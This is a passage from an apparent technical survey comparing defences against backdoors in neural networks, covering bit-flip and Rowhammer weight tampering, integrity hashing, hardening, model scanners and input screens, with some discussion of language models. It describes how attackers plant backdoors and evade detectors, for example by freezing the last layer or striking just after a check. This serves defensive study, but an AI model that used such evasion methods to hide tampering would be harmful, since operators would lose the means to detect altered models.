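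An attack counted as successful only if it reduced accuracy by at least three percentage points without being detected, so a backdoor that left clean accuracy almost unchanged would have counted as a failure even if its trigger worked every time. The second check might react to triggered inputs, but these tests do not show whether it does. An operator worried about backdoors would do better to use BitShield for the instructions and hashes for the weights.

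### How many inputs meet an altered model

If a service receives $r$ inputs a second and checks all its weights every $T$ seconds, an altered model can process up to

$$N = rT$$

inputs before the next check, not counting those that arrive while the operator restores the weights. At 100 inputs a second and one check a minute, this is $100 \times 60 = 6{,}000$, or 3,000 on average if the attacker strikes at a random moment.

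The limit also reduces what the operator has to review after an alarm, because only the answers given since the last successful check are in doubt. If the service keeps its inputs, the operator can rerun those 6,000 inputs on the restored model and see which answers change.

Some operators may prefer to check a small random sample more often. If each check detects the change with probability $p$, independently of earlier checks, the average number of inputs before detection is

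$$rT\left(\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

Reading 1% of the weights every 0.6 seconds takes as much work as reading all of them once a minute. If the attacker has changed 150 weights, each sample has about a 78% chance of detecting the attack, and an average of about 47 inputs get through before detection. If the attacker has changed a single weight, that chance falls to 1%, the average rises to 5,970 inputs, and there is no upper limit on how many can get through. Sampling is therefore much better against Targeted Bit Trojan, but a full check is better against OneFlip, which needs only one bit flip.

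RADAR avoids most of this exposure by checking the weights every time the model uses them. An attack carried out while the model is running can get around a periodic check, according to the RADAR paper.

### Zeroing the weights or reloading them

Once a check has found a change, the operator can set the affected weights to zero or copy back the original values. RADAR sets them to zero because this takes almost no time and does not require a second copy of the model. Most weights are close to zero, so replacing a very large wrong value with zero removes most of the damage. However, zeroing also erases the unaltered weights in the same group.

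| Network | Weights per group | Accuracy before the attack | After ten flips | After zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8 | 90.2% | 18.0% | 81.1% |
| ResNet-20 | 32 | 90.2% | 18.0% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 128 | 69.8% | 0.2% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 69.8% | 0.2% | 60.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, accuracy on ResNet-18 recovers to above 69%, but the detailed results for ten flips do not support this. Smaller groups give better results but require more signatures.

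Zeroing is less suitable for backdoors. The last layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 5,120 weights, or ten groups of 512. The largest version of Targeted Bit Trojan changes 188 of them, and since each group's weights are spread across the whole layer, every group would probably contain some changed weights. If a group's new signature is effectively random, it has a three in four chance of differing from the old one. RADAR would almost certainly detect the attack, but it would zero about three-quarters of the last layer and leave the attacker's changes in the rest. The resulting model would be less accurate and might still contain part of the backdoor.

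Kummer and colleagues' method, Crossfire, makes zeroing more exact. Before deployment, it sets the smallest 75% of the weights to zero, because attackers tend to flip bits in weights close to zero. Setting an altered weight to zero then often restores its original value. Crossfire uses hashes of rows and columns to locate the altered weights, and a longer hash of the whole layer to check whether the repair was exact. It restored the original weights exactly in more than half of the tests with up to 25 flips by the progressive bit-flip attack, and in 41% of those with 15 flips by the attack designed for graph networks.

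An exact match with the original weights is much better evidence of a successful repair than recovered accuracy, since a trojaned model can also be accurate. Restoring the weights from an intact copy always gives an exact match. Restoring all of them can be slow, but an operator who stores a separate hash for each block of weights needs to replace only the blocks that changed.

Neither method stops the attacker from attacking again. With Rowhammer, restored weights in the same weak cells are as vulnerable as before. Chen and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs about 17.5 hours to search 256 MB of memory for such cells, but the attacker does not have to repeat the search for each attack.

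If the attacker needs $a$ seconds to alter the weights again after each repair, and $a$ is less than $T$, the share of time that the service runs an altered model is

$$\frac{T-a}{T}.$$

If the weights are checked every minute and an attacker needs six seconds to alter them, 90% of inputs would reach an altered model, even if every check detected the change and every repair worked. The attacker could also trigger alarms to keep the service busy reloading.

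Checking more often helps if the attack takes longer than the interval between checks. Kummer and colleagues put the time for 25 flips at several hours, so a check every minute would undo the first flips long before the attacker finished. An attack that needs one flip leaves much less time. After an alarm, the operator therefore also has to remove the attacker's access, for example by moving the service to a machine not shared with strangers. If an intruder has administrator rights, the operator has to rebuild the system from trusted software before reloading the weights.

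### Hardening before deployment

Hardening, unlike detection, alters the model in advance so that an attacker has to make more changes. *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the original weights but attaches small extra classifiers to several inner layers. Each can classify an input from the features at its layer, so the input does not have to go through the whole network. For every input, Aegis chooses several of these classifiers at random and uses the first one whose confidence is above a threshold. A bit flip in the last layer has no effect on inputs classified at an earlier layer.

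An attacker who knows about the exits could try to alter the layers that affect most of them. To prepare for this, Wang and colleagues train the extra classifiers on features from two copies of the network, one clean and one with simulated bit flips. They assume an attacker who knows everything about the defence except the random choices it makes while running. They aim only to make attacks harder, since an attacker who can flip enough bits will still succeed. ProFlip needed 35 times as many flips to reach a similar success rate on a model protected by Aegis.

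Chen and colleagues found that Aegis was less effective against attackers who knew about it and wanted to ruin accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. Aegis stopped 63.8% of these attacks and reduced accuracy by 1.2 points. The protected models ran faster than the originals because many inputs exited the network early.

*An Empirical Study of Aegis* (Saragih, Goel and colleagues, 2024), a student project, tested the method on handwritten digits. In one type of network, most digits left at the early exits because they were easy for the first few classifiers to recognise with confidence. This makes the exit easier to predict, so an attacker could concentrate on the layers before it.

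They also ran ProFlip with 50 flips on models whose extra classifiers were trained in different ways. The attack succeeded 13.4% to 22.4% of the time when the classifiers were trained with simulated flips, and 10.6% to 12.7% of the time when they were trained with ordinary variations of the training pictures, such as rotation and blurring. The second method protected all four models better, although it didn't involve bit flips. If the test included pictures of the target digit, even a model without a backdoor would show a success rate of about 10%, so most of these attacks would have largely failed. The attacker did not adapt to the defence, and the study gives no success rate for an unprotected model, so it is unclear how much the extra classifiers themselves contributed.

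Random exits also give less protection if the attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

Another form of hardening restricts the values a weight can take. In a binarised network, many or all weights are either −1 or +1, so a flip can reverse a weight but can't make it very large. Wang and colleagues report that an attacker needs 40 to 300 times as many flips to ruin such a network's accuracy. The owner has to train the network from scratch in this format, and it usually loses some accuracy.

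Binarisation defends against attacks on accuracy but makes backdoors easier to plant. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Targeted Bit Trojan needed 206 bit flips on an ordinary network and only 50 on a binarised one for a similar success rate. This is probably because the attack flips about four bits to give an 8-bit weight its new value, whereas a binarised weight has only one bit to flip.

### Protection in memory and processors

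Error-correcting memory protects the instructions and stored hashes as well as the weights, but it can miss triple flips and does not stop ordinary writes by an intruder. *RADAR* points out that Rowhammer can also change the extra bits the hardware uses for correction. Wang and colleagues add that some small devices used for neural networks do not have error-correcting memory.

A Rowhammer attacker is likely to cause many single bit flips while looking for a useful combination, so a sudden increase in corrected memory errors is a reason to check the weights immediately.

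Some processors also offer a trusted execution environment, such as Intel's SGX or Arm's TrustZone, which isolates a small program and its memory from other software, including the operating system. Kummer and colleagues suggest storing the reference hashes and original bait weights there. An intruder with administrator rights then can't change them through ordinary memory writes. Rowhammer flips bits without writing to them, though, so isolation alone may not stop it. The hardware also has to check the protected memory for changes, and not every design does.

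Large models don't fit in the protected memory of many systems, so their weights usually stay in ordinary memory. A program that checks the weights from inside the trusted environment then has to rely on the operating system to find them. An intruder who controls the operating system can direct the program to a clean copy while the model uses an altered one, or suppress the alarm. Running the whole model in a trusted environment would avoid this, but it needs suitable hardware and usually makes the model slower.

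### Language models

Checking a language model takes longer because it has more weights. A model with eight billion 8-bit weights occupies 8 GB. If one processor core can hash 2 GB a second, a full check takes four seconds, so a check every minute would use about 7% of that core's time. Reading the weights would also use memory bandwidth that the model needs. RADAR's two-bit signatures would need about 3.9 MB with groups of 512 weights, compared with 5.6 KB for ResNet-18.

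*LM-Fix* (2025) describes a lighter check that uses the repeated structure of language models. It compares data from the running model with stored reference data and does not have to judge whether the model's answers make sense. In the best configuration, it detected up to 99% of single bit flips and nearly all attacks with more than two flips, and added 1% to 7.7% to the running time. *BitFlipScope* (2025) focuses on locating flipped bits in language models and recovering from them. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) proposes a way to harden language models without further training.

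An operator could combine a light check every few seconds with a full hash every minute. The light check would catch most changes early. It might miss the same flip every time, but the full hash would still limit the exposure to about 6,000 inputs at 100 inputs a second.

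## Which defences can be compared fairly

RADAR detected about 96% of bit flips on ResNet-18, while HASHTAG detected every attack on six image classifiers. These rates can't be compared directly because RADAR's is measured per flip and HASHTAG's per attack, and an attack can be detected by catching just one of its flips. If RADAR has an independent 96% chance of catching each flip in an attack of ten, it will practically never miss all ten, so the two defences may be equally good at detecting attacks.

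Differences of this kind run through the literature on backdoor defence, and they are larger between categories than within them.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

The rates of two defences compare directly only if both defences had the same job to do. A fair test meets six conditions:

1. The model is in the same state at the start, either clean or trojaned.
2. The attacker has the same access to the model and acts at the same time.
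3. The defenders have the same resources, such as clean data, a reference copy or other models to learn from.
4. Both defences make the same kind of decision, whether about a model, an input or a block of weights.
5. Both stay within the same limits on time, memory and lost accuracy.
6. Each defence faces an attacker who knows how it works and tries to evade it.

The sixth condition means that the two defences may have to face different attacks. An attacker who wants to evade STRIP has to make the model's predictions uncertain on blended copies of triggered pictures, but this doesn't help evade a check of the weights' hash. If researchers test both defences only with an attack designed to evade one of them, the other has an advantage. Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of the 183 papers they reviewed considered an adaptive attacker.

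The conditions give the following results for the five categories of defence:

| | Inspection | Removal | Input screening | Integrity checks | Hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Directly | System level | System level | System level, if the scanner runs on the weights in use | System level, if the scanner runs on the weights in use |
| Removal | | Directly | System level | Not at all | Not at all |
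| Input screening | | | Directly | System level, if the model was clean at the start | System level, if the model was clean at the start |
| Integrity checks | | | | Directly | System level |
| Hardening | | | | | Directly |

"System level" means that both defences can reduce the harm from the same attack, but they make different decisions. A researcher can compare the results for the whole service, such as how many triggered inputs still succeed. A model scanner's 97% true-positive rate can't be compared directly with an input screen's 98%, because the first is a percentage of models and the second is a percentage of inputs.

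Removal methods and integrity checks cannot be compared fairly because they deal with different attacks. If the backdoor was already in the model when the operator made the reference copy, an integrity check cannot detect it, because the weights still match the copy. If the backdoor was added later, the operator can restore the original weights and does not need a removal method. Hardening makes a clean model more difficult to change later, so it has no attack in common with removal either. A cautious operator might use both, but no test could show that one is better than the other.

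Inspection usually takes place before deployment, while integrity checks and hardening counter attacks that come after it. An operator could also scan the weights of a running service, and the scanner would then face the same attacks as an integrity check. Input screening can be compared with more categories of defence than removal can, because it works the same way whether the backdoor arrived with the model or an attacker planted it later.

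### Comparisons that researchers have chosen

Two methods in the same category can still rely on very different resources. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) considers a company that has a trusted image classifier and retrains it on new data it cannot fully check. This situation lies between the two games. The company has a clean earlier version of the model, but retraining changes the weights for legitimate reasons, so a hash mismatch does not prove tampering.

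Their method, MIST, measures whether the model has changed more than it would in ordinary retraining. It runs clean test pictures through both versions and makes a histogram of the values in the last convolutional layer for each label the model predicts. The distance between the old and new histograms gives one number per label, and together these numbers form a vector $x$. To find out what is normal, the company trains and retrains 15 classifiers on trusted data and computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of their vectors. MIST then computes

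$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

and flags the update if $D^2$ is above a threshold that 99.9% of clean updates should stay below, assuming a normal distribution.

Across four datasets and eight attacks, MIST correctly classified an average of 95% of models as clean or trojaned, compared with 75% for FeatuRE, 73% for ABS and 64% for Neural Cleanse, three existing detectors. About half of the models were clean, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

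Pasini and colleagues compared MIST with three detectors that inspect a whole model before deployment, and left out input screens such as STRIP and repair methods such as pruning. This is the right category, since all four methods test whether a model has a backdoor. But MIST had a trusted earlier version of the model and learned from 15 examples of clean retraining, while the other three detectors had neither. Pasini and colleagues acknowledge this difference and explain that no earlier detector was designed for their setting.

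The 20-point lead over FeatuRE therefore reflects both the quality of the method and the value of the extra information. Giving the earlier version to the other detectors would help separate the two. For example, a researcher could run Neural Cleanse on both versions and flag any label whose smallest working patch had shrunk sharply. Pasini and colleagues did not test such a variant.

The earlier version also becomes less useful as the model changes. After one update, MIST wrongly flagged none of 40 clean models. After a further clean update, it wrongly flagged 6 of 40 when it still used the same 15 examples as its standard. An operator comparing MIST with a detector that ignores the model's history would have to report how many updates the model had received since the earlier version.

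Doan and colleagues chose a comparison between categories. They argue that the natural rivals of Februus, which cleans each input, are methods that repair the model. STRIP only flags a triggered picture, whereas Februus and a repaired model both try to classify it correctly. This is a reasonable argument for a comparison at system level, and they make it with results on German road signs:

| Method | What it changes | ASR afterwards | Accuracy afterwards |
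|---|---|---|---|
| Februus | Each input | 0% | 96.64% |
| Neural Cleanse | The model | 0.14% | 92.91% |
| DeepInspect | The model | 3% | 97.1% |

DeepInspect also reconstructs triggers and uses them to retrain the model. The numbers come from three papers, so the trojaned models and triggers differed. The accuracy given for Februus was measured on pictures that had contained a trigger. On ordinary pictures, which make up nearly all of a service's inputs, its accuracy was 95.13%. If the other two accuracies are for ordinary pictures, as is usual for repaired models, Februus is two points less accurate than DeepInspect and two points more accurate than Neural Cleanse.

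The table also omits how much computation and data each defence needs. A repair runs once, while a screen runs on every input. If Februus takes 8 milliseconds per picture, it cleans 450,000 pictures in an hour of computation. A service with 50 requests a second receives that many in two and a half hours, after which a one-hour repair on the same hardware would have used less computation. However, Februus learns from unlabelled pictures, while Doan and colleagues note that the repaired models in their table needed clean, labelled data for retraining.

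Comparisons between attacks can go wrong in the same way. Rakin and colleagues compare their Targeted Bit Trojan with BadNets and an earlier attack called Trojan NN, using the score

$$\frac{\mathrm{CA} + \mathrm{ASR} - 100}{\text{number of weights changed}},$$

with both rates in per cent. On VGG-16 and CIFAR-10, the top line of this fraction is 79.5 for Targeted Bit Trojan, 81.9 for Trojan NN and 87.7 for BadNets. Targeted Bit Trojan comes last until the division by 150, 5,120 and 11 million weights puts it far ahead. The paper also says that Targeted Bit Trojan changes about six million times fewer weights than BadNets, but 11 million divided by 150 is only about 73,000.

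Counting changed weights makes sense for an attacker who has to flip each bit in somebody else's memory. The BadNets attacker trains the network and can change 11 million weights as easily as 150. Rakin and colleagues say that BadNets requires access to the training data, which they consider a much stronger requirement, but this difference is a reason not to rank the two attacks by the number of changed weights. ProFlip is a better comparison for their attack because its attacker also has to flip bits in a deployed model.

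### A scanner for both settings

Yu and colleagues designed their detector, DFBScanner, for both threat models. They intend repositories to scan newly uploaded models with it, and operators to scan running models that an attacker may alter with Rowhammer. DFBScanner examines only the last layer of an image classifier and needs no images.

The last layer turns a vector of features $h$ into a score for each label $i$, using a weight vector $w_i$ and a constant $b_i$ called the bias:

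$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i.$$

Suppose a trigger changes the features from $h$ to $h + \delta$. The attacker's label $t$ then beats another label $j$ if

$$(w_t - w_j)\cdot h + (w_t - w_j)\cdot\delta + (b_t - b_j) > 0.$$

An ordinary picture of class $j$ scores higher for $j$ than for the attacker's label $t$. If the gap is six points without the trigger, the trigger has to raise the score for $t$ by more than six points relative to the score for $j$. Training can achieve this by turning $w_t$ towards $\delta$, making $w_t$ longer or raising $b_t$. Yu and colleagues expect at least one of these changes to make the attacker's label look unusual.

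The change varies with the attack and the architecture, so DFBScanner starts with 62 measurements. They include each label's average weight, its bias, the length of its weight vector and how far that vector's direction differs from those of other labels, along with variations that compare each label with the rest. The scanner keeps the measurements that work best for a given architecture and dataset, and averages them to score each label.

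It then compares the vector of scores $s$ with the average vector $\bar{s}$ of clean models:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{s \cdot \bar{s}}{\lVert s\rVert\,\lVert \bar{s}\rVert}.$$

If the similarity is below a threshold, the scanner flags the model as trojaned and reports the label with the highest score as the attacker's target.

The main test used 1,200 trojaned and 210 clean models, with 12 architectures and four datasets. Some of the results were:

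| Method | What it examines | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFBScanner | Many measurements of the last layer | 97.17% | 0.95% | 1 ms |
| BARBIE | Later layers, with generated inputs | 87.85% | 59.05% | 1.7 hours |
| DQ | Average weights in the last layer | 64.08% | 11.43% | 0.2 ms |
| Neural Cleanse | Smallest working patch for each label | 45.33% | 13.81% | 4 minutes to over a day |

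The 45.33% figure for Neural Cleanse doesn't match the paper's own results for the four datasets, which average about 58%. The gap to DFBScanner is large with either figure.

This part of the evaluation meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison. All the methods classified the same models as clean or trojaned, and Yu and colleagues adjusted the older methods' thresholds to suit the new models. However, the methods did not have equal resources. DFBScanner does not need the training images that Neural Cleanse had, but it needed examples of trojaned models to select its measurements. Neural Cleanse can work without such examples.

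Yu and colleagues trained 160 clean and 864 trojaned models to configure the detectors. The one-millisecond time excludes this work, which is reasonable for a repository with thousands of similar classifiers but not for a hospital that wants to check one unusual model. However, the configuration does not have to include every attack. When it covered a random half of them, the true-positive rate was still between 88% and 100%, depending on the dataset.

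Another version needs no configuration models and looks for outliers within a batch. In a test with one trojaned model for each of 18 combinations of architecture and dataset, it found all 18 and wrongly flagged one of 382 clean models. It requires a batch with many models of the same architecture trained on the same data, nearly all of them clean.

To test defences for models attacked while in use, Yu and colleagues planted backdoors in 8-bit classifiers with two bit-flip attacks, Targeted Bit Trojan and HPT. DFBScanner found all 40 altered models and raised no false alarms in 20 checks of clean ones, taking 0.22 milliseconds per model. DQ found 24 of the 40, and MM-BD, a scanner that works with generated inputs, found 17. DFBScanner's false-positive rate remains uncertain, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still have a 12% chance of raising no alarm in 20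 checks.

The result shows that a scanner run on the altered weights can detect the backdoor, which answers part of a question that Rakin and colleagues left open.

But the test does not show that DFBScanner is a good defence for a clean model in use. Targeted Bit Trojan changes only the last layer, the only layer DFBScanner checks. Yu and colleagues say that most bit-flip attacks also change only the last layer, and HPT is presumably one of them. Groan instead flips bits in a public encoder and leaves the company's own decoder unchanged, so a scanner that reads only the decoder's last layer would find no difference.

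The test also compared DFBScanner only with other scanners. The operator of a clean model can keep a reference copy, so the obvious alternative is an integrity check. A processor core that hashes 2 GB a second needs under 3 microseconds to hash the 5,120 weights in the last layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, and about 5.5 milliseconds to hash all 11 million weights in the network. Hashing the whole network would take 25 times as long as DFBScanner's 0.22 milliseconds, but it would detect any change in any layer and give no false alarms on unchanged weights. Hashing only the last layer would be about 80 times faster than DFBScanner and would also have found every backdoor that changed that layer.

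DFBScanner therefore has an advantage on a running service mainly when nobody kept a reference copy of the weights, or when legitimate updates have changed them since the copy was made.

Yu and colleagues also tested attackers who know how DFBScanner works. One trains a clean model, freezes its last layer and plants the backdoor by retraining only the earlier layers. DFBScanner then detected 11.7% of the trojaned models on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs. Evading detection this way lowered clean accuracy by two to three points and the attack success rate by eight to nine points.

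Even those few detections are not evidence that the scanner detected the backdoor. The frozen layer is identical to a clean model's, so a scanner that reads only this layer can flag the trojaned model only if it would also wrongly flag the clean one.

The older detectors were not tested against attacks designed to evade them, or against the attack that freezes the last layer. Yu and colleagues point out that freezing the last layer should also defeat DQ. It might have little effect on Neural Cleanse, which tests how the whole model responds to patches. Neural Cleanse found 52.78% of ordinary backdoors on CIFAR-10, and if it did nearly as well on models with a frozen last layer, it would beat DFBScanner on those models by a wide margin. The ranking in the main test may therefore hold only for attackers who do not try to evade the scanner.

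### Why the error rates do not carry over

Even accurate true-positive and false-positive rates apply only to the kind of check researchers measured them for. In a repository of 10,000 models with 1% trojaned, DFBScanner's rates in the main test would give about 97 correct alarms and 94 false ones, so about half of the flagged models would be clean. Neural Cleanse's rates would give about 45 correct alarms and 1,367 false ones.

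The false-positive rate of 0.95%, the only one given in the paper's abstract, comes from 2 false alarms on 210 clean models. On the full benchmark of 4,320 trojaned and 382 clean models, the true-positive rate was almost the same, but DFBScanner flagged 16 of the clean models, or 4.19%. At that rate, it would raise about 415 false alarms in the repository, and four in five flagged models would be clean.

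Suppose an operator scans one clean model in memory every second, or 86,400 times a day. DFBScanner computes its scores from the weights alone, with no random element, so every scan gives the same verdict as long as the weights do not change. The operator therefore gets either no false alarms or 86,400 a day, not the roughly 820 that multiplying 0.95% by the number of scans would suggest.

The first scan will show whether the scanner flags a model that the operator knows to be clean. If it does, the operator can adjust the threshold or choose another tool. If it doesn't, there will be no false alarms until the weights change. The 0.95% rate is the share of clean models that the scanner flags, so it doesn't measure how often the scanner will flag a particular one.

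If DFBScanner misses an altered model once, it will also miss it on every later scan, so scanning more often does not raise the true-positive rate above 97%. Checking a new random sample of the weights each time does give the defender another chance to detect the change.

Input screens have a third pattern of errors because they check each input separately. A screen with a 1% false-positive rate therefore flags about 1% of legitimate requests for as long as it is in use.

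Scan speed is not a fair basis for comparison either, because the time an attacker has to use an altered model depends on the time between scans rather than the length of each scan. With one scan a minute, the attacker can have up to a minute, whether the scan takes 0.2 milliseconds or a second. Yu and colleagues compare DFBScanner's 0.2-millisecond scan with an attack that plants a backdoor in about 10 milliseconds, and conclude that the scanner can prevent such an attack on a running model, but their comparison leaves out the time between scans.

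### A measure for whole systems

To compare defences from different categories, researchers need to measure something that matters to the operator in both threat models. A suitable measure would have three parts, all under a stated mix of attacks:

- the number of triggered inputs that succeed before the operator restores or replaces the model;
- the clean accuracy lost, meaning the share of ordinary inputs that would have had a correct answer without the defence but do not get one with it;
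- the total cost, including preparation, checks, extra computation for each input and the work of investigating alarms.

Lost accuracy, as defined here, measures the damage from repairing a model and from screening its inputs on the same scale. Users lose four correct answers in every 100 when a repair lowers accuracy by four points, and about one when a screen refuses 1% of legitimate inputs.

For each kind of attack $a$ in the mix, let $n_a$ be the number of services in which the attacker manages to plant or deliver a backdoor, $q_a$ the number of triggered inputs the attacker sends per second, and $\tau_a$ the average number of seconds before recovery. If $\mathrm{ASR}_a$ is the attack success rate with the defence in place, the expected number of successful triggered inputs is

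$$S = \sum_a n_a\, q_a\, \tau_a\, \mathrm{ASR}_a.$$

The five categories of defence act mainly on three of these factors. Hardening lowers $n_a$ by making some attacks fail. Inspection reduces $\tau_a$ to zero for the models it catches before deployment, and integrity checks shorten $\tau_a$ for models altered in use. Removal and input screening lower $\mathrm{ASR}_a$.

Take 1,000 services. Ten receive a trojaned model, an attacker alters the weights of ten others in memory, and the remaining 980 have no attacker. In each of the 20 attacked services, the attacker sends one triggered input a second for an hour, and the input succeeds unless the defence stops it. Restoring the weights takes no time. With error rates from the published tests, the results are roughly as follows:

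| Defence | Successes, attackers ignore the defence | Successes, attackers evade it | Harm to legitimate use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72,000 | 72,000 | None | None |
| DFBScanner before deployment | 37,000 | 67,800 | 9 clean models rejected | Configuration, then one scan per model |
| Full hash every minute | 36,300 | 36,600 | None | Reading every weight once a minute |
| DFBScanner and hash | 1,300 | 32,400 | 9 clean models rejected | Both of the above |
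| STRIP | 1,300 | 71,300 | 1% of requests flagged | At least ten extra model runs per request |

The hash row shows how the calculation works. The hash does not protect the ten services that received a trojaned model, so 36,000 triggered inputs succeed there. In the other ten, an attacker who attacks at a random moment has 30 seconds on average until the next check, which adds 300 successful inputs. An attacker who knows the schedule can attack just after a check and get the full 60 seconds, which adds 600 instead of 300.

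The attackers who evade DFBScanner freeze the last layer, and the detection rate was measured on CIFAR-10. Those who evade STRIP make triggered inputs look like clean ones, as Costales and colleagues did with handwritten digits. The calculation ignores the accuracy and attack success rate that these attackers must give up. It also assumes that no attacker can reach the reference copy or the checking program.

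The last two rows show the same result against attackers who ignore the defence, although the scanner and hash examine weights and STRIP examines inputs. STRIP takes far more computation, however, and inconveniences users in all 1,000 services. It is also nearly useless once attackers adapt. The scanner and hash lose much of their value too, but only for models that arrived trojaned.

These numbers are not a ranking of the defences, because the error rates come from separate tests on small image classifiers and the mix of attacks is invented. With the hash alone, about 600 triggered inputs would succeed if all 20 attackers altered weights in memory, but all 72,000 would succeed if all 20 models arrived trojaned. A researcher who publishes such a total should also give the results for each attack, so that operators can apply the mix they expect.

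Combining the three parts into a single score would require a weight for each. The right weights depend on what the service does, so the operator has to set them.

### What the benchmarks report

No widely used benchmark, including TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench, reports how many triggered inputs succeed before an operator restores a model. These two collections of code let researchers plant the same backdoors in many models and run different defences on them. Both Yu and colleagues and Pasini and colleagues used BackdoorBench to make trojaned models. Sharing code makes comparisons within a category much fairer, because every defence can face the same attack with the same settings. However, the collections concentrate on backdoors planted before deployment, and their main measures are clean accuracy and attack success rate.

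In a broader set of experiments, published in November 2025, Abad and colleagues tested 16 defences against five attacks on three datasets. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time. They included models without a backdoor, so the results show part of the harm that the defences do to legitimate users. But Abad and colleagues define backdoor attacks as attacks during training, and none of the 16 defences protects the weights of a clean model in use.

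They also state that their experiments do not follow one threat model, because each defence has its own assumptions. On ImageNet, only Metasift reduced the attack success rate to 1% or less while keeping clean accuracy between about 66% and 80%. Metasift finds clean examples in the training data before training begins. NAD, which retrains a finished model, ruined accuracy on the same task. This comparison could help a company that trains its own model, but one that downloads a finished model cannot use Metasift.

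Abad and colleagues recommend that researchers report running time with and without a defence on the same hardware, and the defence's effect on models that have no backdoor. Following these recommendations would provide much of the information about added running time and lost accuracy, but not the number of triggered inputs that succeed before recovery.

Yu and colleagues' collection of 5,124 trojaned models comes closest to covering both threat models, since it includes 40 models that they altered with bit flips. However, they scanned the altered models as finished files, without a running service, a schedule of checks or an attacker sending inputs. To report the system-level measure, a benchmark would have to simulate the passage of time, specifying when the attacker changes the weights, how fast triggered inputs arrive, when each defence runs and how long recovery takes.
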